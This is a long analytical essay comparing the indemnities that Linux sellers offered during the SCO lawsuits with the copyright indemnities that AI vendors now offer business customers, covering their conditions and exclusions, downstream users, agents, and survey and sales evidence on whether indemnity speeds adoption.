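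Linus Torvalds had no objection to HP's promise as long as HP wasn't "paying SCO for it or similar". He thought it might be a cynical marketing tactic, but asked why HP shouldn't offer indemnity if customers wanted it. Fink said HP had paid SCO nothing, which would satisfy Torvalds's condition. The condition was sensible because money paid to SCO would help it sue other people, while money spent defending a customer would help defeat it.

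### Whether indemnity lends a weak claim credit

Some opponents worried that offering an indemnity would make SCO's claim look stronger. SCO cited HP's offer as confirmation that Linux users were at risk and said, in a statement quoted in Miller, that HP's actions were "driving the Linux industry towards a licensing program". Fink called this "an interesting spin" and said that HP had no official position on whether SCO's claims were valid and that the courts would decide.

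SCO had argued the opposite all summer. In August, McBride said that IBM and Red Hat, by refusing to indemnify, had painted "a Linux liability target on the backs of their customers". As LWN noted in *HP offers indemnification* (2003), SCO had treated the lack of an indemnity as support for its claims and now treated an indemnity as support too. But an offer and a refusal can't both make SCO's claims more likely to be true. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that SCO is right and a 50% chance that HP will offer an indemnity. If a refusal would raise the customer's estimate that SCO is right to 15%, an offer must lower it to 5%, because the two equally likely estimates must average 10%. SCO's shares fell by almost 10% after HP's announcement. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought HP had strengthened SCO's case.

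SCO also demanded more of other sellers than of itself. Its own licence for Linux disclaimed all indemnities and any warranty that the software did not infringe other people's rights.

A more practical worry is that an indemnity gives the claimant a richer target. In August 2003, before HP's offer, LWN speculated that SCO might first sue customers whose vendors had promised to indemnify them. Those customers would turn to the vendor, which might pay SCO to settle. SCO wanted vendors to offer indemnities. In January 2004 McBride said that confident vendors should "put their money where their mouth is", according to eWeek's *Intel Enters the SCO/Linux Wars on OSDLs Side* (2004).

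A seller has more reason than a customer to fight a claim. Without protection, Marlow's cheapest choice was to pay $279,600 for SCO's licences. If 1,000 companies in its position did the same, SCO would collect $279.6 million. A seller that had indemnified all of them could contest the shared questions once, for perhaps $20 million. Accepting SCO's licence might also have forced a distributor to stop selling Linux, because the licence gave no right to distribute the software and, as LWN explained, its terms conflicted with the GPL.

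Some customers paid SCO for a licence. EV1Servers, a web-hosting business, bought one in early 2004 to remove uncertainty for its clients, Tech Monitor reported, but said that it did not endorse SCO's claims. The purchase gave SCO money and a named licensee, which probably did more for SCO's credibility than HP's promise to fight did.

### Who pays for a victory that everyone shares

A judgment against SCO would have helped every Linux user, because American courts generally do not let a claimant that has fully argued and lost an issue reopen it against a new defendant. If SCO had won, users who took no part in the case could still have argued their own side, although later judges might have found the first ruling persuasive. The benefit extends only to the issues the court decides. If IBM had won because its contract allowed what it did, for example, that would not have settled whether Linux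 users infringed a copyright. The jury's finding that Novell had kept the Unix copyrights was useful to every Linux user, because SCO cannot sue over copyrights it does not own.

Economists call a benefit of this kind a public good, meaning that nobody can easily exclude those who did not pay. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods. Let *V* be the total profit that Linux sellers would gain from defeating SCO, *s* one seller's share of it, and *C* the cost of the lawsuit. A seller will sue alone only if *s* × *V* is greater than *C*. If *V* is $100 million and *C* is $30 million, the industry would gain $70 million from suing, but a seller with a 20% share would gain only $20 million and lose money. The same seller might spend $5 million on an indemnity that brings in $8 million of profit, because its rivals' customers don't get the protection. (All these figures are invented.)

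The formula may help explain why Red Hat was the distributor that sued. Tyler cited estimates that Red Hat had as much as 46% of the Linux market, a share that would be worth $46 million in this example. IBM, by contrast, had to pay lawyers in any case because SCO had sued it. It could still have settled for itself alone, and its refusal to do so gave other users some benefit.

Dan Ravicher, a patent lawyer, argued that sellers have a reason to defend customers even without an indemnity. In eWeek's *Yankee Group Sees Open-Source Indemnification Nightmare* (2004), he said Microsoft would want to join any case against a user of its software, because a loss would set a precedent against the product. This argument is weaker for Linux because, unlike Windows, it has multiple sellers, and each could hope that another would step in.

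An indemnity can also give a seller more reason to fight. Once HP had promised to cover its customers' losses, defeating SCO would save HP the money it expected to pay out. If the seller with a 20% share expected to pay $15 million on its promises, its gain from defeating SCO would rise from $20 million to $35 million, making a $30 million lawsuit worthwhile. Sellers could therefore both indemnify their customers and sue SCO, but HP did not sue. Fink told Miller that HP had judged indemnification "better than countersuits and other possible measures", and HP could hope to benefit if IBM and Red Hat won.

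### The defence fund

The OSDL fund spread the cost of fighting the claim among companies that stood to benefit. OSDL (2004) announced it on 12 January with a target of $10 million and more than $3 million in pledges from IBM, Intel, MontaVista (which sold Linux for use inside other devices) and others. Intel and many of its customers had received letters from SCO. An Intel spokesman told InternetNews (*Intel Chips in For Linux Defense*) that the company thought the fund was a better approach than HP's.

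Any Linux user whom SCO sued could apply to OSDL's legal defense fund, but InformationWeek's *Defense Fund For Linux Users* (2004) reported that the case had to raise copyright or similar issues "that affect the Linux industry". The fund would not pay for developers, except Torvalds. LinuxDevices' *OSDL creates legal defense fund* (2004) reported that the first money was expected to go towards his and OSDL's own costs, because SCO had subpoenaed them. Nelson Pratt, OSDL's marketing director, said the threshold for help would not be high. But OSDL wanted courts to decide the issues so that the results would apply across the industry, and did not want the fund to become a general source of money for contract disputes and licence fees. A customer that preferred to settle could therefore expect little help from the fund.

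OSDL's board decided who qualified and guaranteed no set amount, according to InternetNews' *Indemnification* (2005). Its discretion could also work in a customer's favour. When SCO sued AutoZone and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler in March 2004, OSDL's chief executive offered help to both, though they still had to apply and the claim against DaimlerChrysler concerned an old Unix licence rather than Linux. The $3 million in pledges would have covered one and a half defences like Marlow's, and the full $10 million would have covered five. SCO had sent about 1,500 letters, so the fund could protect users in general only if one or two good cases settled the matter.

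Users had little reason to pay into such a fund. *Vendor vs. user funding, centralization* (hazelsct, 2004), a reader comment on LWN, calls collective defence "a classic commons" because users who pay nothing also benefit, while sellers at least gain name recognition and influence. Perens wanted all Linux sellers to support one collective, vendor-neutral defence, because they would never be comfortable indemnifying their competitors' products. In August 2004, by then on OSRM's board, he told an audience that a large defence fund would deter many frivolous lawsuits (Waters, 2004, *Open Source State of the Union*). He compared such insurance for individuals to "meteor insurance", but thought some companies should consider it. Perens had earlier called indemnification meaningless and was now helping to sell it, though through a company independent of any Linux seller.

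### The cost of waiting

Customers could not wait for the judgment Stallings wanted. In January 2004 the court expected to try SCO's case against IBM in April 2005, when a server bought in October 2003 would be 18 months old. But the Delaware judge put Red Hat's suit on hold in 2004, and SCO's bankruptcy trustee did not settle with IBM until 2021. In *The greening of Linux*, Fink replied to IBM and Red Hat that HP's indemnity "solved a real problem today".

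In a TechNewsWorld column, the technology analyst Rob Enderle accused the open-source community of treating Linux buyers as "cannon fodder in the war against SCO". This was unfair to IBM, which was fighting at its own expense. The charge applies better to a column in Linux Today, whose author wished that sellers would say "let them sue", because one solid case against a user would quickly set a precedent, but admitted that they wouldn't wish a lawsuit on anyone. A test case still needs a defendant, and a company can afford to be one if its seller pays for its lawyers.

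Red Hat refused to indemnify its customers in 2003. Oracle began selling Linux support with an indemnity in 2006, and Red Hat then offered one too, according to eWeek's *The Indemnification Card*. Red Hat's lawsuit against SCO was still on hold at the time.

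## What AI developers promise their customers

By the end of 2006, a company could buy Linux with an indemnity from HP, Novell, Oracle or Red Hat. AI vendors were quicker to offer indemnities. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 Adobe offered some enterprise customers an indemnity for images from its Firefly generator. The Verge's *Microsoft says it will take the heat* reported that in September Microsoft told businesses it would take legal responsibility if someone sued them for copyright infringement over their use of Copilot, its family of AI assistants. IBM made its own promise later that month, and Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic followed before the end of the year.

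Microsoft gave three reasons for its Copilot Copyright Commitment. It was charging businesses for Copilot, so it thought any legal trouble they got into by using the product should be Microsoft's problem. It said that Microsoft, rather than its customers, should address authors' concerns about generative AI, a point that Sumability's *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* also highlights. And it had built filters into Copilot to reduce the chance of reproducing protected work, which it required customers to use.

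Jonathan Schwartz of Sun had used the argument about charging against IBM and Dell in 2003. The point about authors is new, because HP took no position on whether SCO had a real grievance. The filters matter mainly because they affect what the promise costs. Novell had told investors that it had no control over the developers who wrote most of its open-source products. But Microsoft could block some infringing text before a customer saw it, and could refuse to pay if the customer had turned the block off.

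### Who gets the promise

All of these sellers make similar offers to defend business customers and pay the judgment or an approved settlement, unless the customer broke one of the conditions. Customers on free versions generally get no such protection, according to *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists its covered products by name and leaves out the free tiers of its coding tools Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. Google requires paid use and does not count free credits as payment, according to the wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

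Sellers also exclude unfinished products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude beta services, and the Google terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* exclude anything Google has not yet made generally available. Microsoft excludes its Early Access Previews. A customer that adopts each feature as soon as it appears may therefore be unprotected much of the time.

An indemnity may cover fewer plans than a buyer would expect. OpenAI promises to cover output for customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and of ChatGPT Enterprise, including its Edu and Healthcare versions. The promise does not name ChatGPT Business, a separate paid plan, so firms on that plan may not be covered.

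In the table, "main agreement" means that the limit depends on the customer's general contract with the seller.

| Seller | Products | Claims | Cap | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilots and eligible OpenAI models on Azure | Output | Main agreement | Leave filters on; on products with adjustable safeguards, follow Microsoft's published list |
| Google | Listed paid services, including generally available Gemini, Imagen and Veo models | Training and output | Main agreement | Have the rights to any data used for tuning; stop using output after a rights holder's notice |
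| OpenAI | API and ChatGPT Enterprise | Output; the service itself | None | Use filters and citation features; leave output unmodified |
| Anthropic | Paid use of its commercial services | Training and output | None | Follow the usage rules; have the rights to inputs |
| Amazon | Listed products, including its Nova and Titan models | Output | None | Turn on filters; keep records; stop using output when told to |
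| IBM | IBM models used through watsonx.ai; some models from other firms | The model and its output | None for IBM's models; capped for others | Get the model through watsonx.ai |

The biggest improvement on Novell's promise to Linux users is the absence of caps. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit most of its liability to the last twelve months' fees but exempt the indemnity from that limit. AWS also exempts its indemnity from damages caps. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI did the same for claims over output and promised not to weaken that protection materially without the customer's written consent.

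Many smaller sellers promise less. A widely repeated figure, attributed to TermScout, a company that reviews and rates contracts, is that 33% of AI vendors indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims. The figure depends on which firms counted as AI vendors, and on whether a promise that covered the software but not its output counted as an indemnity. It also gives a start-up with ten customers the same weight as Microsoft, so the share of customers with an indemnity could be much higher than 33%. Nor does it show how much each indemnity covers. For example, according to TermScout, IBM's standard client agreement puts intellectual property indemnity outside the general cap of twelve months' fees, but does not cover every type of intellectual property.

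### IBM and Red Hat after Linux

In 2003, HP offered to indemnify its Linux customers, and IBM refused to do the same. On 28 September 2023, IBM (2023) announced that its standard intellectual property protection would cover the models it develops for watsonx, its AI platform for businesses.

The two policies are fairly easy to reconcile. IBM trained its Granite models itself and published details of the data, whereas thousands of outsiders had written Linux. It now treats a Granite model much like any other IBM product. But it also indemnifies customers for a few models that other firms made. IBM's *Models*, a page about its document-processing software Docling for watsonx, lists uncapped indemnity for IBM's own model and capped indemnity for others, including Nvidia's Nemotron. For those models, IBM is doing roughly what it declined to do for Linux, taking on risk in someone else's work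 because it sells that work.

IBM's promise also depends on where the customer got the model. Granite is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. IBM's *Supported foundation models in watsonx.ai* limits the indemnity to customers who use the model through that service, and excludes copies from public repositories such as Hugging Face. HP set the same limit in 2003, when it protected customers who got Linux from HP but not those who downloaded the same code for free, so in both cases the customer is buying the promise rather than the software.

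Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019, went further when it announced Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI in May 2024. It had started its assurance programme in 2004 with a replacement warranty and added an indemnity in 2006, and it now said it would also indemnify customers for the Granite models that came with the new product. Companies that paid for the subscription could then run an open-weight model on their own machines with an indemnity from the seller.

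### Training claims and output claims

A training claim alleges that copying works to train a model infringed copyright, and an output claim alleges that something the model produced infringes someone's rights. A rights holder with a training claim will normally sue the developer, since the developer did the copying. The developer's customers have a worry similar to the one SCO created for Linux users, that a court might treat using the product as infringement too or order the product off the market.

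Google Cloud describes its protection as "two-pronged" because it covers claims over both Google's training data and its models' output. The protection applied without any change to existing contracts. Anthropic also covers claims over the data it used to train a model. AWS's clause on generative AI covers only claims that the output infringes.

OpenAI's older *Business Terms* covered claims that its services infringed, and expressly included the training data. Its May 2025 agreement kept the promise about the services but no longer mentioned training data. The agreement probably still covers a claim that the model infringes because of how OpenAI trained it, but Anthropic's terms cover such claims expressly. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI updated the agreement again in December 2025, so customers who signed a year apart may have different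 rights.

Both OpenAI contracts combine the indemnity with something like Red Hat's replacement warranty. If OpenAI thinks a claim against the service is likely, it will buy the rights the customer needs, or replace or modify the service. If neither is commercially practicable, it can end the contract and refund prepaid fees for unused services. Red Hat's customers relied on a promise that they could keep their servers running, which had no such exit. A company that has built its ordering system around one model could lose more from a cancelled contract than from a lawsuit.

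### One claim, from prompt to payment

Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, now pays for a model to help write its catalogue of power tools. An employee asks for safety advice on seven tools, and the model returns text that closely follows passages in seven manuals from one publisher. Marlow prints the catalogue, and the publisher demands payment and then sues. The defence costs $2 million. The court awards $210,000, or $30,000 for each manual, which is the most that American statutory damages allow when infringement is not wilful.

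If Marlow has met the conditions, the seller pays the whole $2.21 million. Marlow could lose this protection at several points, which vary by seller.

| What Marlow did | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in a manual it had no right to use | Ends | Ends for claims arising from it | Ends |
| Switched off a filter | Ends | No specific exclusion | Ends |
| Fine-tuned the model on the manuals without permission | Ends | Ends for claims arising from it | Ends |
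| Edited the text | Ends | Ends for claims arising from the edit | No specific exclusion |
| Should have recognised the copying | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Used wording that infringes a trademark | Ends for that claim | Ends for that claim | Ends for that claim |
| Kept using the text after a warning | No specific exclusion, but Marlow now knows | No specific exclusion, but Marlow now knows | Ends |

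Coverage depends first on the prompt. If the employee had pasted in pages from the manuals and asked for a paraphrase, all three sellers could refuse to pay, because the copied material came from Marlow. The same printed page can therefore be covered or not, depending on a prompt written months earlier. AWS requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify, and a customer of any seller would be wise to save its prompts.

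Sellers differ most in their conditions on filters. OpenAI's indemnity lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant filtering, citation or safety feature. Microsoft's requirements depend on the product. Ordinary Copilots have fixed safety systems, so their customers have nothing to configure. On products with adjustable safeguards, the customer must follow a published list of requirements even if it keeps the default settings, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by independent licensing consultants.

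Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the requirements for companies that build on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The company must add a metaprompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. It must test its product for reproduced third-party content, fix any significant problem and keep the test report. For open-ended writing like Marlow's, it must also run one filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. If there is a claim, the company must prove that it did all this.

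Customers who want faster answers can use an asynchronous filter, which lets text reach the user while the check is still running. Microsoft does not cover any text the filter then flags as protected, even if the user has already seen it. Microsoft can also change its list of required safeguards without changing the contract. SAMexpert reports that customers usually get six months to adopt a new safeguard, but that a requirement for a new product can apply at once.

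Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own data. AWS withdraws its indemnity if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning, so Marlow could train a model on its old catalogues and still be covered if the model copied text from somewhere else. OpenAI's indemnity depends on whether the customer had the right to use the files. Google applies a similar test to data used in customised models, according to Law Insider's copy of its terms. All three are more generous than a rule that ends the indemnity whenever a customer fine-tunes a model.

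OpenAI is stricter about editing. Its output indemnity does not apply if the customer modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services that OpenAI did not provide. Read literally, that removes protection from almost any business that uses a model for writing. Marlow could lose it because an employee fixed a typo or pasted the page into a catalogue with another supplier's photographs. Anthropic has similar exclusions, but they apply only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. If the publisher's complaint concerns sentences that Marlow left alone, Anthropic still has to defend Marlow.

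Linux buyers had the same trouble with HP's exclusion for modified code. A court might read OpenAI's wording narrowly, and OpenAI might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer over a typo. Marlow's lawyers could not rely on either possibility.

All three sellers refuse to pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights. This matters more than it seems, because knowledge is also what makes damages large. At $150,000 a manual, the maximum for wilful infringement, Marlow's damages would come to $1.05 million. But a court that found Marlow wilful would have given its seller an excellent reason not to pay. So the promise has no cap, but the highest statutory awards mostly arise in cases that it excludes. (A rights holder that claims its actual losses could still recover a large sum from an innocent infringer.)

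The trademark exclusion covers nearly every trademark claim a business might face, because these claims usually depend on use of a name or logo in trade, and a wholesaler's catalogue is trade. If the model had given one of Marlow's drills a rival's brand name, the AI vendor would owe nothing on that claim. Anthropic also excludes claims that the customer infringed a patent by carrying out an invention described in the output, which matters to a customer who asks for an engineering design and builds it.

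When the lawyers' letter arrives, Marlow must tell its seller promptly and hand over the defence. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS promise to defend "claims", a word broad enough to include a demand letter. Under Anthropic's terms, late notice ends the obligation only if it materially harms the defence.

Marlow must also stop distributing the catalogue. AWS does not cover claims that arise after a customer has received notice to stop using the output, and Google excludes output that a customer uses after hearing from the rights holder. A demand letter costs the publisher very little, but once Marlow receives one, it must pull the catalogue or risk losing protection for later use, even if it thinks the publisher is wrong. SCO's letters could not have had this effect on HP's customers, who were free to keep running Linux while HP defended them.

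The seller then runs the case. Anthropic can settle without Marlow's agreement unless the settlement would require Marlow to admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. AWS needs the customer's consent to settle, and the customer may not unreasonably refuse. The seller pays any judgment but not the cost of reprinting 50,000 catalogues, and Marlow cannot recover the sales it lost while they were out of circulation. Anthropic's contract makes the indemnity the customer's only remedy for the third-party claims it covers.

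### Building on another company's model

Many businesses use AI models through products that someone else built on them. Suppose a small software firm, Tideline, sells a catalogue-writing tool that sends requests to a developer's model, and Marlow subscribes to Tideline instead of dealing with the developer. Marlow is then a downstream user and has no contract with the developer.

Anthropic promises to defend its customer and the customer's "personnel, successors, and assigns". AWS protects the customer and its employees, officers and directors. If the publisher sues Tideline, Tideline can call on the developer, but Marlow, if sued, can only call on Tideline.

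A pass-through indemnity would fill this gap. Tideline receives protection from the developer and promises its own customers the same protection. But Tideline's promise to Marlow is a separate contract, and Tideline has to keep it whether or not the developer pays. If Tideline promises to cover any output, including text that Marlow edits, but the developer excludes edited text, then after the $2.21 million lawsuit Tideline owes Marlow the full amount and may recover nothing from the developer.

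Even if the terms match, Tideline might have trouble recovering the money from Anthropic. Anthropic covers third-party claims that the customer's use of the service, or the output, violates someone's rights. The publisher's lawsuit against Marlow makes that kind of claim, but Marlow is not Anthropic's customer. Marlow's demand that Tideline honour its contract is against Anthropic's customer, but it is a claim for a debt. Tideline's lawyers could argue that it is in substance a claim about infringing output. Tideline would do better to get Anthropic's agreement in writing before making the promise to Marlow.

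Builders also make a promise to developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their own applications. They also lost OpenAI's protection for any claim against the service that would not have arisen without their application. If the publisher sued OpenAI because of Tideline's tool, Tideline could have to pay OpenAI's lawyers. The exclusion for output combined with other products is also a problem for builders like Tideline, whose whole business is combining a model's output with its own software.

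IBM's *End user terms and conditions* requires partners that embed its products to state that their suppliers disclaim implied warranties, including the warranty of non-infringement. Airtable's *IBM® watsonx™ Additional Terms* makes this disclaimer to users of Airtable, a database product. Such disclaimers shift risk to users, though a partner can still give its own indemnity. A user who has read about IBM's uncapped protection could easily assume that it extends to them.

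Cloud marketplaces have a simpler arrangement, in which the customer contracts directly with the developer. Amazon sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, but treats them as third-party content and does not list them in its own indemnity. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* refers buyers to the seller's own terms for models such as those of AI21 Labs, and a customer who uses Anthropic's Claude Platform through AWS accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. A company that uses five models through one Amazon account may therefore have as many as five different promises.

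Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants and agents. According to SAMexpert, if a customer connects an outside model, Microsoft's indemnity does not cover that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards. HP was more generous with Linux, though only for lawsuits by SCO. It would defend customers even when another company had packaged the distribution it sold them.

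### What the terms do about agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as writing and running code or placing orders, with less supervision than a chatbot needs. Sellers have extended their intellectual property promises to several agents. Google Cloud (2026) included its agent platform in its April list of indemnified services. Amazon added AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent to its own list in August, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

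These promises cover an agent's output but not its actions. If DevOps Agent writes code that infringes someone's copyright, Amazon will defend the customer, subject to the usual conditions. If the same agent breaks the customer's website, the indemnity does not apply. OpenAI's rules for what it calls dots and related agentic features make the customer responsible for an agent's actions. The customer decides what access and authority the agent has, must supervise it as closely as suits the task, and is responsible for the agent's purchases.

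Suppose Marlow tells an agent to order 1,000 drills at $40 each, and the agent orders 10,000. Marlow owes its supplier $400,000 instead of $40,000, and OpenAI's terms direct it to take up errors with its bank or payment company. Amazon similarly makes the customer solely responsible for transactions and disputes under a preview feature that lets agents make payments. None of the output indemnities would cover the mistaken order, because it isn't a third-party claim about intellectual property.

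Agents also make it harder to tell what counts as output. A chatbot that writes a product description has generated it, but an agent may search the web, find a photograph and put it in Marlow's catalogue. AWS covers output generated by a model in response to the customer's inputs or data, a definition that doesn't fit a copied photograph well. OpenAI excludes output that comes from a third party's product or content offered through its service. Google Cloud's list of indemnified services includes the use of Google Search to ground a model's answers, which means basing them on current web pages. According to SAMexpert, customers of Web IQ, Microsoft's newer service for the same purpose, must pay any licence fees that publishers charge and are responsible for some third-party claims over how they display or use the results.

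Supervision may matter for copyright too. If an agent writes and publishes a catalogue page that nobody at Marlow reads, Marlow can honestly say it did not know about the copying, but the exclusion also applies when the customer should have known. OpenAI's terms already require customers to review what their agents do, so a seller could argue that the required review would have revealed the copying. That argument would get stronger as Marlow handed more work to agents and published more of its catalogue unread.

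## Whether indemnity speeds adoption

Sellers offer indemnities partly to win over cautious buyers. This can only work if legal risk is keeping some companies out of the market and an indemnity brings them in. Linux is a good test of both conditions because HP, IBM and their rivals sold similar machines for years on different legal terms. The SCO lawsuit put off some companies, probably a small minority, but there is little sign that indemnities brought them back.

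### What companies said

In July 2003 the research firm Evans Data asked more than 400 Linux developers whether SCO's lawsuit would affect their companies' use of Linux. According to its *Only One in Ten Linux Developers Said the SCO Lawsuit will Impact* (2003), 12% expected an effect, more than 70% answered "probably not" or "absolutely not", and 17% had no opinion. The survey probably understates how worried the companies' lawyers and finance directors were, because Linux developers tend to think well of Linux and few of them decide how much legal risk their employer takes.

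Robert Frances Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 15 companies later that year. None had concluded that it was liable, though about half had asked their lawyers, as Floyd reported in *New Survey Finds No Linux 'Chill' From SCO Suit*. Like Jones at Groklaw, many put too much faith in the GPL. The sample was also small. Even if the firm had picked the companies at random and none had changed its plans, as many as 18% of all companies might still have done so.

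Gartner found more concern at one of its data centre conferences, where 20% of chief information officers said SCO's litigation would significantly affect their Linux plans, according to ADTmag's *IT slow to embrace enterprise Linux*. Gartner may have caused some of that concern. In November 2003 its analyst George Weiss told clients to keep quiet about their Linux systems and, where feasible, delay high-performance ones until the end of March 2004, though he also advised them not to pay SCO.

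By early 2006, fear of SCO's lawsuits had faded or was confined to a few companies. In an InformationWeek survey described in *Linux's Life Beyond Servers* (Ambrosio, 2006), two-thirds of respondents said the lawsuits had not affected their decisions about open-source software. Another 24% said it was too soon to tell, and 9% had limited, postponed or ruled out using it because of the lawsuits. "Postponed" could mean a month or three years, so we can't tell from the 9% how many sales Linux lost.

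These surveys asked about the lawsuit, and a company can worry about a lawsuit without wanting an indemnity. Yankee Group did ask about indemnity, and 45% of its larger respondents were concerned about it. DiDio called that survey of 7,000 organisations independent, but Yankee ran it with Sunbelt Software, which sold tools for Windows. ITWeb reported that respondents to an earlier joint survey came from the readers of Sunbelt's Windows newsletter. If Yankee recruited the same way in 2004, many respondents already had reasons to prefer Windows.

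Forrester, another research firm, reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 after surveying 36 North American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue each. The subtitle of its report, *Linux IP Litigation*, described users as "indifferent to indemnification". Respondents took the survey online in return for a summary of the results and a chance to win a $50 gift certificate, so they may not have been the people who approved contracts.

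In February 2005 the research firm IDC published a survey of 200 IT professionals about what their companies required of sellers. InternetNews reported that more than 40% had no formal policy on indemnity, but about 75% of companies with over 1,000 employees had one. The policies covered proprietary software as well as open source, so SCO was not the only reason for them. A company with a policy can also make exceptions.

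The companies most afraid of SCO had good reason not to discuss their Linux plans. Unilever's technology chief announced in early 2003 that Linux would be the company's strategic server platform, but a year later declined to give ADTmag an update. At least five companies also declined to discuss their Linux plans with Floyd. If such companies also avoided surveys, the surveys understate the lawsuit's effect.

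eWeek's *Is SCO Denting Customers Buying Plans?* reported that visitors to the LinuxWorld trade show in January 2004 said SCO had not put them off Linux. A systems analyst at a large bank was testing Red Hat and said the bank might switch to SUSE unless Red Hat matched Novell's indemnity. The bank was going to run Linux either way. For buyers like that, an indemnity changes which vendor they choose but doesn't increase Linux adoption.

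### What companies bought

The growth figures below are IDC's estimates of how much Linux server revenue grew in each quarter from the same quarter a year earlier. They come from IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Posted Double Digits Revenue Growth in the Fourth Quarter* (2004) and from reports of its other estimates in Proffitt's *IDC Releases Server Numbers* (2003), ZDNet's *Server Growth Beats Analyst Forecast*, Network Computing, CRN's *Linux Server Revenue Experiences Growth*, InternetNews' *IDC* and ITWeb.

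| Quarter | Growth in Linux server revenue | Large sellers with a Linux server indemnity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2002 | 41% | None (SCO had not yet sued) | Proffitt |
| Q3 2003 | 49.8% | None in force | ZDNet |
| Q4 2003 | 63.1% | HP | IDC |
| Q3 2004 | 42.6% | HP, Novell | Network Computing |
| Q4 2004 | 35.6% | HP, Novell | CRN |
| Q2 2005 | 45.1% | HP, Novell | InternetNews |
| Q4 2005 | 20.8% | HP, Novell | ITWeb |

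Growth was faster in the third quarter of 2003, after SCO sent its letters, than before the lawsuit. "It looks like people are just buying them anyway," said Jean Bozman, an IDC analyst.

Growth then jumped to 63.1% in the first quarter of HP's promise, but exchange rates probably explain much of the jump. IDC said the whole server market grew 11.4% that quarter, and only 3% without currency effects. If Linux sales got the same lift, they would have grown about 51% without it, close to the previous quarter's figure. Growth also slowed after Novell joined HP in offering indemnity. Part of the slowdown came from the market getting larger, which makes the same dollar increase a smaller percentage, but the dollar increases shrank too. Fourth-quarter Linux revenue rose by about $370 million in 2003, $340 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2005.

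Netcraft, which monitors websites, tracked the operating systems behind about 24,000 sites run by 1,500 large firms, a group it thought resembled the companies that received SCO's threatening letters. In the two months after the letters went out, Linux made a net gain of more than 100 sites, and the companies that moved to it included Deutsche Bank and the broker Schwab. That is only 0.4% of the sites, and companies had probably planned many of the moves before the letters arrived. Still, the letters had not driven large numbers of companies off Linux, at least on their public websites. Netcraft thought ordinary competition from Windows and Sun's Solaris was a bigger obstacle for Linux than the letters.

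Buyers had more practical complaints. Weiss estimated in ADTmag that Red Hat had certified about 650 applications for its version of Linux, while Windows had up to 40,000. Linux also ran poorly on machines with more than four processors, and some hardware lacked drivers. An indemnity would not have solved any of these problems. Burt (2006) reported in *Server Slam* that Linux servers still earned $5.7 billion in 2005, putting Linux third among server operating systems for the first time.

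### The SourceForge study

Sales figures can't show how fast Linux would have grown without SCO. *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project* (Wen, Forman and Graham, 2013) came closer by studying SourceForge, then the largest website where programmers shared open-source projects. Wen's doctoral dissertation, *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (2012), describes the method most fully.

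The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It compared the change in projects that the lawsuit should have hurt with the change in other projects over the same months, because a before-and-after comparison of Linux projects alone would mix the lawsuit's effect with everything else that changed that spring. Suppose a Linux project and an unrelated one each get 1,000 downloads a month before the lawsuit, and afterwards the unrelated project gets 800 and the Linux project 680. The method attributes the gap of 120 downloads, 15% of 800, to the lawsuit. This is only right if the Linux project would also have fallen to 800 without the lawsuit.

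The data ran from January 2002 to July 2003, covering 14 months before the lawsuit and five from March 2003. The researchers stopped there because Red Hat sued SCO in August, which might have changed people's minds again. They measured user interest by downloads, and developer activity by the number of requests for bug fixes, patches and new features that a project completed.

They expected the lawsuit to hurt projects that worked on the Linux kernel, the code SCO claimed, and business applications that ran only on Linux. The number of projects in each group, calculated from Wen's averages, matters as much as the results.

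| Group | Fall in downloads relative to other projects | Projects | Fall in completed requests relative to other projects | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 15% | About 65 | 45% | About 21 |
| Business applications that run only on Linux | 34% | About 17 | 86% | About 2 |

The 86% figure is based on about two projects. A job change that spring by the main programmer on one of them could have produced much the same result, so the figure is weak evidence about the lawsuit.

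The dissertation's summary gives the fall in kernel developers' activity as 60%, but the published figure of 45% is correct. Both figures come from much the same estimate, a coefficient of about −0.60. Because the statistical model uses logarithms, that coefficient means activity fell to about 55% of what it would otherwise have been.

The results for downloads are more solid but still uncertain. For kernel projects, the standard error is consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of about 28%. For business applications, the range is a fall of about 14% to 51%, which may be too narrow because standard errors tend to be unreliable when an affected group has only 17 members. Wen also compared the Linux business applications with a closer match, business software that could run on other systems, and still found a fall of about 26%.

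Wen also ran a check that assumed the lawsuit began three months early. If the method works, the affected projects should not already have been falling behind in those months. Kernel projects did about 17% better than the others. Wen took this as support because it was not a decline, but some of the later fall might be a return to normal after a good winter. When the model allowed for those three months, the fall in kernel downloads shrank to about 12%. Downloads of business applications were already about 18% lower before the lawsuit. That gap was not statistically significant, but a test on 17 projects can easily miss a real one.

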